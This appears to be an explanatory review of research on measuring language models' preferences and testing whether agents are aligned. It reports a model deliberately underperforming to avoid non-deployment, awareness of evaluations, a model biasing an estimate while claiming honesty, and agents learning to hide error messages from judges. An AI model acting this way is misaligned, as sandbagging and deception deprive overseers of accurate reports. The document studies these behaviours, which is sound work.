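The Bradley–Terry model gives each outcome only one number, so the same gap between two outcomes always means the same chance of choosing the better one. Under the Thurstonian model, each outcome has a mean and a standard deviation, and the chance depends on both. If two outcomes have means 1 apart and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the language model is predicted to pick the better one 92% of the time. If one of the standard deviations is 2 instead, that falls to 69%. A large standard deviation can therefore represent an outcome that the language model treats inconsistently whatever it compares it with.

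### How consistent were the choices?

One sign of an ordering is that a model's preferences contain no cycles. A cycle occurs when the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the chance of a cycle at below 1% for the largest models. Larger models also gave more decisive answers, which changed less when the options were swapped.

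The researchers then tested whether the fitted utilities could predict choices on pairs they had left out of the fitting. A prediction was correct if the model more often chose the outcome with the higher mean utility. Accuracy rose steadily with model size.

These results depend in part on the list of outcomes. Almost any system that has learned what people like would rank a kayak above an asteroid strike, and pairs like that rarely produce cycles or wrong predictions. Choosing close pairs for the fitting partly offsets this, but a model could still order 500 very different outcomes well and be inconsistent about 50 similar ones.

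Lotteries test whether a model's utilities measure the distances between outcomes as well as their order. If they do, the utility of an even chance of $100 or nothing should be halfway between the utilities of $100 and of nothing. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models came closer to this rule, even when the prompt left the probabilities out. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average utility of each possible candidate winning, weighted by their chances. This is better evidence of distances than choice frequencies, because inferring distances from frequencies requires assuming a pattern of errors.

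The utilities of larger models were also more similar to one another, even when the models came from different developers. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models' training data overlap. If so, several models agreeing on an ordering adds little evidence that people share it.

### How many lives for one life?

The best-known results from *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates between human lives. The researchers asked models to compare different quantities of the same and of different goods, such as numbers of lives in various countries. They then fitted a curve for each good X,

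U(N) = a × ln N + b,

where N is the quantity, and a and b are numbers fitted separately for each good. Under this curve, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. Two quantities are worth the same when their curves give equal utilities. If a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the second, one life there is worth ten in the first, because ln 10 is about 2.3.

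GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, and one atheist's life about as much as ten Christian lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

The direction of these preferences is more certain than the exact exchange rates. When a is 1, an error of only 0.7 in the difference between two utilities doubles or halves the rate. The rate can also depend on the quantity. Suppose a is 1 for one country and 0.8 for another, and one life in the second is worth ten in the first. By the same curves, 1,000 lives in the second would be worth only about 2,500 in the first, or 2.5 each instead of ten.

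No people answered the same questions, so these rates don't measure a gap between GPT-4o and the public. The rates conflict with the principle that lives count equally, which many people would endorse, but people might also violate that principle when choosing between such pairs.

### Position, wording and indifference

A forced choice always produces an answer, even if the model has no preference. Some models then pick according to position. When Mazeika and colleagues examined pairs with no clear favourite, GPT-4o tended to answer A whichever outcome was labelled A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B.

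They argue that picking the same letter in both orders is how a model expresses indifference when it can't declare a tie. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered A in both orders. It consistently chose the money when the amount rose to $10,000 and the car when the amount fell to $1,000. Averaging the two orders turns "always A" into a 50% preference for each outcome. Across many models, this averaging made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices.

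This is a good reply to the charge that position effects make all the answers meaningless, since the money and the car clearly affected the answers at $1,000 and $10,000. But it doesn't show that GPT-4o was indifferent at $3,000. Someone who is indifferent between a car and $3,000 should prefer $3,100 to the car. If GPT-4o still answered A in both orders at $3,100 and at $4,000, its preferences would be incomplete, because it would have no settled ranking of the car and the money over that range. Averaging the two orders would give 50% both in that case and in a tie, so the average can't distinguish them.

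A tester could add a third option for "no preference", but models might overuse it on uncomfortable questions. Chawla and colleagues report that models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases or say that they are picking at random. They discarded answers that named neither option and allowed for random picks in their formula:

P(i chosen over j) = α/2 + (1 − α) × σ(θᵢ − θⱼ).

Here α is the share of answers the model gives at random, θ is an option's score, and σ is the S-shaped Bradley–Terry curve. If α is 0.4, the model can choose an option at most 80% of the time, however strongly it prefers that option.

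Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether superficial changes to the prompt affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, renamed the options and put long passages of software code before the questions. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. But a correlation across a varied list depends mostly on the large differences in utility, so it can stay high even when options with similar utilities swap order. These small shifts could still change an exchange rate considerably.

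Changes to the situation matter more than changes to the wording. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put models in scenarios with different levels of economic pressure, social pressure, danger to the community and hierarchy. Prompts about social norms significantly affected eight of the ten values measured, and prompts about hierarchy affected six. Asking models to reason step by step before answering also changed their scores.

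A change like this doesn't prove that a model lacks an ordering. A person may also put obedience higher in an emergency than at a party, which is consistent if the description of each outcome includes the circumstances. But a tester who measures the ordering with questions that give no context and ask for a one-letter answer can't assume it will still apply when the model is reasoning through a task under pressure.

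### One ordering or several?

Chawla and colleagues think that many inconsistencies in models' answers come from several orderings inside one model. They tested seven open models on four sets of 50 items, asking about every pair in each set:

| Items | Question |
|---|---|
| Jokes | Which is funnier? |
| People in the path of a self-driving car | Which person should be sacrificed? |
| US cities | Which has the larger population? |
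| Radioactive isotopes | Which has the longer half-life? |

Each prompt had four versions: two wordings, each with and without a role such as a professional comedian. Each version presented the two options in both orders, labelled with random letters.

The researchers tested whether the choices satisfied a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model usually chooses i over j and j over k, it should choose i over k at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Choice probabilities under the Bradley–Terry model always satisfy this rule. The researchers measured how far the observed choices departed from it and compared the result with 1,000 sets of choices simulated from a single noisy ordering.

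The choices broke the rule more than the simulations did in nearly every combination of model and items. Every model still showed significant violations on every set of items when the researchers analysed each prompt version and presentation order separately, so pooling different prompts didn't cause this.

Failing this test doesn't rule out the kind of ordering that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. Chawla and colleagues treat the Thurstonian model as obeying the rule, but it is guaranteed to do so only if every outcome has the same spread, and Mazeika and colleagues let the spreads differ. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 5, 0.1 and 0.1. The model predicts a choice of B over C almost every time, A over B 58% of the time, and A over C 66% of the time. The rule requires A over C almost every time too, so the model breaks it even though its means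 put the outcomes in order.

A cycle in the majority choices is stronger evidence, because no set of Thurstonian means can produce one. Chawla and colleagues found one in GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Several consistent orderings can combine to produce a cycle like this. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same effect in voting in the 18th century. Suppose a model follows each of these orderings a third of the time: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model may contain such a mixture because it learns from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and then from many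 raters who may apply different standards.

They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry orderings, each with its own share of the choices and rate of random answers. The table lists the effective number of orderings, which is 1 when a single ordering accounts for all the choices and rises as other orderings account for more of them.

| Model | Moral choices | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
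|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6 (unreliable fit) | 3.0 | 4.1 |

The researchers then hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices on them. The mixture predicted at least as well as a single ordering in most cases, with the largest improvements on half-lives and moral choices. This is evidence that the extra orderings capture something real, since orderings that only fitted noise wouldn't help with new pairs.

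The exact counts are less reliable. A score of 4.9 is close to the limit of five, and in tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five. The mixture also doesn't explain every violation of transitivity. Gemma 3 12B's choices were intransitive for jokes, cities and half-lives, yet the method found a single ordering for each. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish several orderings from errors that affect related items together.

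A model can have several orderings without having several sets of values. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared 50 cities by population, two of its orderings ranked Denver third, while its main ordering ranked it 41st. Denver's true rank is 19th. Population is a matter of fact, so the disagreement reflects confused knowledge. Similar confusion could explain some of the disagreement in the moral choices.

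The two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Mazeika and colleagues used a wide range of outcomes and found that the largest models were the most consistent. Chawla and colleagues used a stricter test, with sets of similar items, on models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The largest models might pass that test, but neither study shows whether they would.

### What a mixture does to a test

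Suppose a language model controls the parcel robot and uses one of two orderings each time someone asks it a question. In 60% of cases it ranks the options as the owner does, with the corridor first, then the short way past the vase, then staying put. In the other 40% it ranks staying put above the short way.

The model always ranks the corridor above the short way but ranks the short way above staying put only 60% of the time, so it passes a single two-question test 60% of the time. If the tester repeats the second question 101 times and takes the majority answer, the model passes 98% of the time. Repetition helps when wrong answers are slips, but here it hides the second ordering. If the robot behaves as the model answers, it will still refuse to deliver the parcel in 40% of the runs where a trolley blocks the corridor, with a regret of 6 each time.

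The frequencies also give the wrong distances. Both of the model's orderings might contain a strong preference between the short way and staying put, in opposite directions, but a Bradley–Terry fit with β at 1 turns a 60% preference into a gap of only 0.4. A tester who sets a tolerance for regret could then dismiss the disagreement as a near-tie.

The tester can look for a mixture of orderings by reporting how often the model gives each answer instead of only the majority answer. They can also ask two related questions in one conversation. If the model picks a new ordering for every question, it will rank staying put first in both answers 16% of the time. If it keeps one ordering for the whole conversation, that rises to 40%. Chawla and colleagues assume that the model picks a new ordering for each comparison, but they asked about each pair in a separate prompt, so their data don't show whether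 it would keep one ordering through a conversation. This matters because a user may get one ordering for an entire task.

### Do models rank things as people do?

The most direct comparison uses the same pairs for people and models. The moral choices in Chawla and colleagues' study come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. The mixture method found three orderings in the human choices. The largest, covering 59% of choices, favored sparing children and pregnant women. Another, covering 26%, favored sparing doctors, executives and people obeying the law, often at the expense of children and pregnant women.

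Gemma 4 31B's single ordering had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the most common human ordering, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The older Gemma 3 12B matched neither of the two human orderings. Because people and models faced the same kinds of choice, the correlation is evidence of partial agreement. It also means that Gemma 4 31B disagrees with the people behind the 26%, which a single human average would have hidden.

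Mazeika and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with simulated US citizens. They gave another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, profiles drawn from US census data and had it vote as six different citizens on each question. Training Llama 3.1 8B on these votes raised its agreement with the simulated majority on new questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. Both models judged the same pairs, but the result shows only that training can bring one model closer to another model's simulation of the American public.

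In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied everyday choices using 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. GPT-4o labeled each option with the main value behind it, and the researchers grouped these values into four broad ones. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose between the options. Reversing the order of the options left 92.5% of their choices unchanged.

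A value's win rate against another is the share of dilemmas between the two in which the model chose the first. Chen and colleagues averaged each value's win rates against the other three to get its overall score. "Benevolence and connection" scored lowest for all three models. "Exploration and growth" scored higher than both that value and "security and stability", but not significantly higher than "achievement and impact".

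No people chose between the same options, so the study can't show whether the models give connection less weight than people do. Win rates also depend on what the dilemmas contain. If many posts are about whether to leave a miserable friendship for an exciting job, someone who greatly values connection may still choose the job. Measuring the weight of connection would require pairs that differ in the amount of connection and little else. The labels add some uncertainty too, although two authors checked 800 of them and accepted 92%.

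Zhang and colleagues compared answers from 106 models with those of about 95,000 people who took part in the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. They used survey items to score people and models on ten values from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The closed models they profiled were on average 0.98 from the human average and the open models 0.75, compared with a human baseline of 0.53. Most of the leading models were closest to a group that puts high value on stimulation, power and self-direction and makes up only about a tenth of respondents.

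This comparison uses a questionnaire, so it provides little evidence about trade-offs. Someone who rates both security and independence as very important hasn't said which they would give up for the other. A model that tends to agree with anything positive could score high on many values and end up far from the human average, even if it would make the same choices as people when two values conflict. The models also answered in scenarios that the survey respondents never saw.

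Zhang and colleagues also found that models' answers varied less than people's. Eleven of 21 representative models had less variation than any national group in the survey. But this compares repeated answers from the same system with answers from different people. One person answering the survey many times might also vary less than a country.

The same issue affects *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which compared human and model verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The dataset has 51,776 human verdicts, about 32 for each dilemma. The researchers asked each model for as many verdicts as people had given, with a reason each time, and compared how often people and models judged the behaviour acceptable.

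The best single models differed from people by an average of 25 percentage points. The gap was small when nearly everyone agreed but grew to about 34 points when people were evenly split, because models often kept giving the same verdict. This may not matter for a test against one person's ordering, because a model could match that person on every dilemma and still fail to reproduce the division among 32 people.

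People and models judged the same underlying situations, which makes this a firmer comparison than a general survey. But the models read posts that GPT-4o mini had rewritten to make them harder to recognise from training data, and a rewrite can drop details that affected the human verdicts. The task was also to judge one person's behaviour rather than to choose between two outcomes.

Russo and colleagues used a language-model classifier to identify the values mentioned in the reasons. The ten values that models mentioned most made up 81.6% of their mentions, while the ten that people mentioned most made up 35.2% of theirs. Nine values were in both top tens, but autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the people's. When the prompt included values that people often mention on a topic, the models' reasons became more varied and their verdicts moved closer to people's.

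The narrower range is evidence about how models justify their verdicts, as long as the classifier treats polished paragraphs and hurried forum comments alike. It doesn't show how models rank the values they mention. Two people can mention both autonomy and care in every reason they give, yet rank them in opposite order whenever the two conflict.

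## Do an agent's answers predict what it does?

Asking an agent to compare two outcomes measures only its answer. If a parcel robot's answers and movements come from the same set of weights, its answer also predicts its behaviour. But a robot controlled by a language model might answer that taking the corridor is better than breaking the vase, and then break the vase anyway.

A robot's answers may not match its actions because the answers have no connection to whatever selects its route. For example, the model may have learned how people talk about vases, but learned its routes by copying old delivery logs. The robot may also lack skill and misjudge the width of its load, or the model may give whatever answer passes the test. The tester needs to know which reason applies, because better steering would help a clumsy robot but not one that answers to pass the test.

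### Do preferred outcomes make a model try harder?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the outcomes that language models choose also motivate them in ordinary work. They used seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, and four sets of outcomes. Three sets involved saving lives, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth contained political policies. They fitted utilities to each model's choices in each set, using Mazeika and colleagues' method.

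On average, the 28 resulting rankings predicted 94.4% of choices on held-out pairs, and none predicted fewer than 88.9%. Some of these predictions were easy because many options differed in the number of lives saved, and the models almost always ranked saving more members of a group above saving fewer.

The models then wrote essays, grant-proposal abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese passages into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The researchers gave each model pairs of prompts that differed only in this outcome. One outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third.

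Three other language models judged which entry in each pair was better, without seeing the promised outcomes. They saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. They judged 8,400 pairs in total, 75 for each combination of model, task and outcome set.

If preferred outcomes worked as incentives, the entries written for them should have won more than half the time. The panel picked a winner in 3,865 pairs, and the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time on average, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

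The researchers ran three further comparisons to check that the set-up could detect a difference in quality.

| First version of the prompt | Second version | First version won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | No such urging | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

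Urging the models to do their best reliably improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could write better and the judges could detect the improvement. The models wrote worse when promised a harmful outcome, which shows that a promised consequence can also affect quality. However, the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the worse writing may be a mild refusal rather than a sign of low utility.

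Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't produce an effect either, and the preferred side's win rate didn't rise steadily with the gap in utility. The 10% of pairs with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3%, which may be chance but would be worth retesting.

The average result is fairly precise, but results for single combinations are not. Each combination had about 138 untied pairs, so after the correction for 28 tests, the preferred side had to win roughly 63% of them to count as reliably better. A small increase in a model's effort on one task could have gone unnoticed. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the most advanced models because of cost.

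The stakes may not have seemed real to the models, either. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Do LLMs Have Desires*, a commenter points out that it is hard to put human lives at stake in an essay task and keep it realistic. The reply is that the researchers also had to avoid hinting at what they wanted from the models.

More importantly, the experiment measured effort rather than choice. A robot could always take the corridor because it ranks that route first, yet carry parcels no more carefully for recipients it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences aren't evidence that those preferences affect behaviour in other contexts. That is a fair warning against relying on a ranking alone, but their results don't show whether the ranking predicts which of two actions a model takes.

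### When does a ranking predict behaviour?

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured how five leading models ranked 72 possible donation recipients, then looked for signs of these rankings in separate conversations. In the table, a correlation of 1 means the two orders were identical.

| Behaviour | Relation to the model's ranking |
|---|---|
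| Advising a user which of two recipients to fund | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among recipients | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing more often to advise on less-preferred recipients | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | Slightly more accurate for preferred recipients in two models, less accurate in one, no clear relation in two |
| Completing longer tasks with tools | No significant relation |

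An agent's answers predict its behaviour less well as the behaviour becomes less like the original question. Advising a user whom to fund is very close to saying which recipient is better. The prompt also called the decision subjective, and Slama and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given the models permission to use their own preferences.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found that preferences can also affect answers that should be neutral. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. In one version of the prompt, the user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause if it was below. Another version reversed the rule. Although the rule has no bearing on the number of spots, most models shifted their estimates towards the side of the threshold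 that would fund the good cause.

In another of their tests, a user asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick the activities they had ranked higher in a separate conversation. In an exploratory experiment, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

These results suggest that preferences can affect behaviour, though Betley and colleagues note that the biases were often small. The results may differ from those of the writing experiment because a model can secure a donation by changing one number, but must improve a whole essay to win a competition. The models differed too. Claude models showed some of the clearest biases in the giraffe task, and Zhou and Ackerman didn't test any Claude models as writers.

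A tester can reduce the gap between what an agent says and what it does by giving its choices consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models chose between tasks and then had to perform the ones they chose. The models showed stable tendencies, such as choosing shorter tasks when the work was tedious.

Games can help separate preferences from skill. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used those preferences to predict the models' choices in the last round of several games. No later rounds remained, so poor planning couldn't explain a mismatch. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with.

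### Do models follow their stated values when giving advice?

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) compared the values that models endorsed with the values in the advice they wrote. For each of 4,941 dilemmas, a model said whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten values, such as security and tradition. It then advised the user, once immediately and once after four steps of written reasoning. Another language model labelled the values in the advice.

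The table shows how well the labels matched on 500 of the dilemmas. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

All four models did better than chance but fell far short of a perfect match, and reasoning made three of them less consistent. GPT-4o's reasoning often mentioned values such as power and achievement that its advice left out. Rewriting its final advice to fit its stated values raised its score from 0.45 to as much as 0.58, while correcting only its reasoning barely helped. A tester therefore has to check the final advice as well as the reasoning.

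The low scores don't mean that the models usually acted against their values. If a model endorsed both security and tradition but its advice dealt only with security, tradition counted as neutral and the score fell. The average distance between GPT-4o's labels implies that at most 17% of them flipped from encouraging a value to discouraging it, or the reverse. The program's labels for the advice also matched human annotators' labels only moderately well, so some mismatches are probably labelling errors.

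Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, criticise research on agents' values for relying heavily on forced choices between two options, because a forced answer doesn't reflect preference alone.

### Asking for actions instead of preferences

To test conduct, a tester can put the agent in a situation and see what it does. Brown and colleagues developed three such tests for agents whose inner workings the tester can't inspect. In each test, the tester knows the person's weights and passes the agent if every action it takes is one the person counts as best. The tests never fail an aligned agent but can pass a misaligned one. They differ in how the tester chooses the situations, or states.

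One test uses critical states, where a typical action is much worse than the best one. A state s is critical if

Q\*(s, best action) − average over a of Q\*(s, a) > t,

where Q\*(s, a) is the return, by the person's weights, from taking action a and then acting as well as possible. The tester sets the threshold t. The next table applies this to the parcel robot, assuming that giving up ends the run.

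| State | Value of each action to the owner | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor open | Corridor 10, short way 6, give up 0 | 4.7 |
| Corridor blocked | Short way 6, give up 0 | 3 |
| Partway along the corridor | Go on 10, give up 0 | 5 |

With t at 4, the test leaves out the blocked corridor, so it passes the robot with a vase weight of −12, even though that robot would refuse to deliver the parcel there. Lowering t to 2 fixes this. At either threshold, the test also includes every point along the corridor, though all of these check the same thing.

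A less repetitive test uses teaching trajectories. An algorithm selects a few demonstrations from which a learner could work out the person's rewards. The tester hides the actions and asks the agent what it would do at each step. For the parcel robot, one demonstration could follow the open corridor and another could take the short way round the trolley. The algorithm avoids redundant demonstrations, but each one still contains many steps that reveal little.

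The shortest test uses only the states that produce the faces of the aligned reward polytope. To find them, the tester removes the redundant inequalities and keeps the states that produced the rest, then asks the agent for an action in each one. The test for the parcel robot has only two questions, one with the corridor open and one with it blocked.

Asking an agent for an action gives less information than checking the inequality directly. A robot with a vase weight of 0 values the corridor and the short way equally, so it may take the corridor and pass by luck. A comparison that allowed ties would show that it has no preference. An agent's action also depends on what it plans to do next, but each inequality assumes that the agent will follow the person's policy for the rest of the run.

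Brown and colleagues compared the tests on random grids of different sizes, using misaligned agents with random reward weights.

| Test | Number of questions | False passes |
|---|---|---|
| Critical states | Most, and grows with the grid even if the rewards stay equally simple | Depend heavily on the threshold |
| Teaching trajectories | Fewer than critical states, more than polytope states | Occasional |
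| Polytope states | Few, but grows with the number of features | More than teaching trajectories |
| Trajectory comparisons | Few | None |

Teaching trajectories were the most accurate of the action tests, but they took the most computing to prepare. Polytope states are a reasonable choice when the tester needs to limit the number of questions and can accept a few more false passes.

The perfect record of trajectory comparisons depends on how the researchers made the agents. Every agent followed the best policy for some set of weights, so its ranking was guaranteed to match its behaviour. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well comparisons work when an agent's answers don't match its actions, or how well the action tests handle erratic agents.

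Asking a language model what it would do also tests only its answers. To test its actions, the tester has to give it the tools and the task, then check the log of what it did, as the office benchmark for unauthorised changes does.

### Why isn't one right action enough?

A right action shows what the agent did once in one state. If the tester knows that the agent is rational, a right action at least rules out some weights. Without that assumption, it provides no information about what the agent would do in other states.

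The agent may act differently the next time it is in the same state. Suppose a robot breaks the vase on one run in ten, at random. It has a 35% chance of getting through ten test runs without breaking it, and the tester needs 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. More runs reduce the chance of a false pass but never remove it.

Brown and colleagues point out one exception. If the world has a finite number of states and the tester can read the probability the agent gives each action in every state, the tester can check that the agent gives zero probability to actions the person would reject. Few testers have that much access, and most real tasks have too many states to check.

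### What if the agent answers to pass?

Relying on repeated runs means assuming that the agent acts the same way whether or not it is being tested. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model with the goal of advancing mathematical research was told that it wouldn't be deployed if more than half its answers were correct. The model scored lower than without that instruction, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

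This shows that a model can change its answers to get a particular test result, but not how often models do so unprompted, because the researchers supplied both the goal and the rule. Slama and colleagues cite monitoring from 2025 that found no evidence of leading models deliberately underperforming unprompted.

Without such a prompt, a model can behave differently in tests only if it recognises that it is being tested. This appears to be a practical concern. According to Betley and colleagues, the developer's own recent reports on Claude models describe high honesty overall, with exceptions related to the models' awareness of graders and evaluations.

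A model can identify a suspicious set-up and still give a biased answer, as Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning on the giraffe question shows. In one run, an estimate below 40 million would send money to the good cause. According to a summary of its reasoning, the model described the bet as an attempt to manipulate its answer and said it would ignore it. Its estimate then fell from 54 million to 48 million, 41 million and 36 million, while it kept saying it was being honest. A single run could be ordinary second-guessing, so the difference in average estimates when the researchers reversed the bet is stronger evidence.

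An agent's promise to be honest is weak evidence that it is aligned, because it is easy to tell that people want to hear it. Suppose 99% of aligned agents would say they wouldn't break a vase to save ten seconds, and 95% of misaligned agents would say the same because they have learned what people like to hear. If the tester initially puts the probability of alignment at 50%, this answer raises it only to 51%. Ten more such questions add little if misaligned agents can use the same knowledge to answer them all.

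Questions on which reasonable people differ are more informative. An agent that only knows what people generally approve of can't tell whether a particular owner thinks two deliveries justify three broken vases. If a misaligned agent has to guess, it matches the owner half the time, so an aligned agent is about twice as likely to match on each question. That advantage disappears if the misaligned agent can find out the owner's preferences, and even a perfect set of answers wouldn't show that an agent acts on those answers.

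The giraffe experiment suggests a way to test behaviour without relying on a single approved answer. The tester runs the same task under two conditions that shouldn't affect what the agent does and compares the results. For example, the parcel robot could make deliveries with a camera visibly recording and with the camera apparently switched off. If it breaks the vase on 2% of recorded runs and 10% of the others, about 140 runs in each condition would give the tester an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But if the robot detects that someone is still watching, both sets of runs may look equally good.

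## When are human judgements a poor standard?

When a tester uses a person's choices as the answer key, asking more questions reduces the effect of occasional mistakes. It doesn't help if the person can't see what the agent did, has no settled ranking to report, or shares the agent with people who want something else. Some researchers also argue that preferences are the wrong standard, however well a tester measures them.

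### Judges who see only part of the run

Human judgements can be a poor standard when people see only part of what the agent did. Suppose the parcel robot's owner sees only the delivered parcel and a photograph of the floor. In one run, the robot takes the short way and leaves the broken vase where it fell, for a return of 6. In another, it breaks the vase and puts the pieces in a cupboard. The owner would mind this more if they knew, so this run is worth 5. But a clean floor usually means that the robot took the corridor, which is worth 10. If the owner thinks there is a 20% chance that a clean floor hides a broken vase, they would value the second run at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 and prefer it to the first, even though it is worse. They would do so as long as they put that chance below 80%.

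Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what happens when developers train an agent on judgements like these. They assume that the person forms a belief about each run from what they see, and then chooses by the return they expect:

P(o chosen over o′) = σ(β(E[G | o] − E[G | o′])).

Here o and o′ are what the person sees of the two runs, E[G | o] is the return they expect after seeing o, and σ is the S-shaped Bradley–Terry curve. A learning program built as if the person saw everything will treat how good a run looks as how good it is.

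Lang and colleagues prove that if each event always looks the same to the person, and the behaviour that looks best isn't actually the best, an agent trained this way must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the best behaviour. In deceptive inflation, the agent's runs look better because the person overestimates them more. In overjustification, the agent gives up real value to stop the person underestimating its runs.

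In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The agent can suppress error messages, and the person reads only the log. The table shows the values for a person who sees one success in the log and thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failed installation.

| What the agent did | Log | True value | Apparent value |
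|---|---|---|---|
| Installed both | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| Installed the drivers and stopped | One success | 1 | −2 |
| Failed to install CUDA, error shown | One success, one error | −4 | −4 |
| Failed to install CUDA, error hidden | One success | −5 | −2 |

If the CUDA installation works half the time, trying it with error messages on is worth 3.5 on average, and trying it with them off is worth 3. But trying it with them off looks worth 4.5 to a human judge, so the agent learns to hide errors.

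A more suspicious judge can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1. If the judge is 90% sure that a log with one success hides a failure, stopping appears to be worth −4.4. Trying the installation with errors shown is worth −2.5, and the judge values it correctly because any failure is visible. The agent therefore tries the installation instead of stopping.

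One remedy is to give the learning program a description of what the person believes when they see each log, so that it can search for true values that would explain their choices. Lang and colleagues tried this on four versions of two small examples. Ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while the corrected training found it in three of the four, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. They simulated the person and gave the program that person's exact beliefs, which wouldn't be possible with a real judge. Even then, some values remained undetermined, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so comparing logs can't show how much the person would mind the difference.

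The better remedy for a tester is to show the judge more of what happened. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many judgements from partial views with a few from full views, which take more work to collect. A test with only a few questions could use full views throughout, since checking two pairs of runs in full takes little work. The evidence must come from a source that the agent can't edit. The researchers' model leaves out agents that report on their own work, such as one that assures a client that their investments are growing. They also suggest letting the judge question the agent about what happened, but that works only if the tester can get truthful answers.

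### Choices that go round in a circle

Even people with full information may not have a consistent order of preference. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky asked people to choose between pairs drawn from five gambles. The first gave a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each gamble after that raised the chance by 1 in 24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, ending with an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Tversky showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc instead of numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win.

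In Tversky's experiment, several participants usually chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles on the list, but the better chance of winning when comparing the first gamble with the last, so their preferences formed a cycle. They seemed to go by the prize whenever the chances looked about the same. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but the small differences it ignores add up. Tversky had picked participants who seemed to choose this way in an earlier session, so his experiment shows that such cycles occur but doesn't measure how common they are.

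The same habit would spoil a test of the parcel robot. Suppose there are five routes, each five seconds faster than the one before but one percentage point more likely to result in a broken vase. An owner who ignores one-point differences picks the faster route in every neighbouring pair, but prefers the slowest route to the fastest because four points of extra risk is too much. A tester who asks only about neighbouring routes will conclude that the fastest is best. If the tester also asks about the slowest and fastest routes, no set of weights fits all five answers, so every agent fails.

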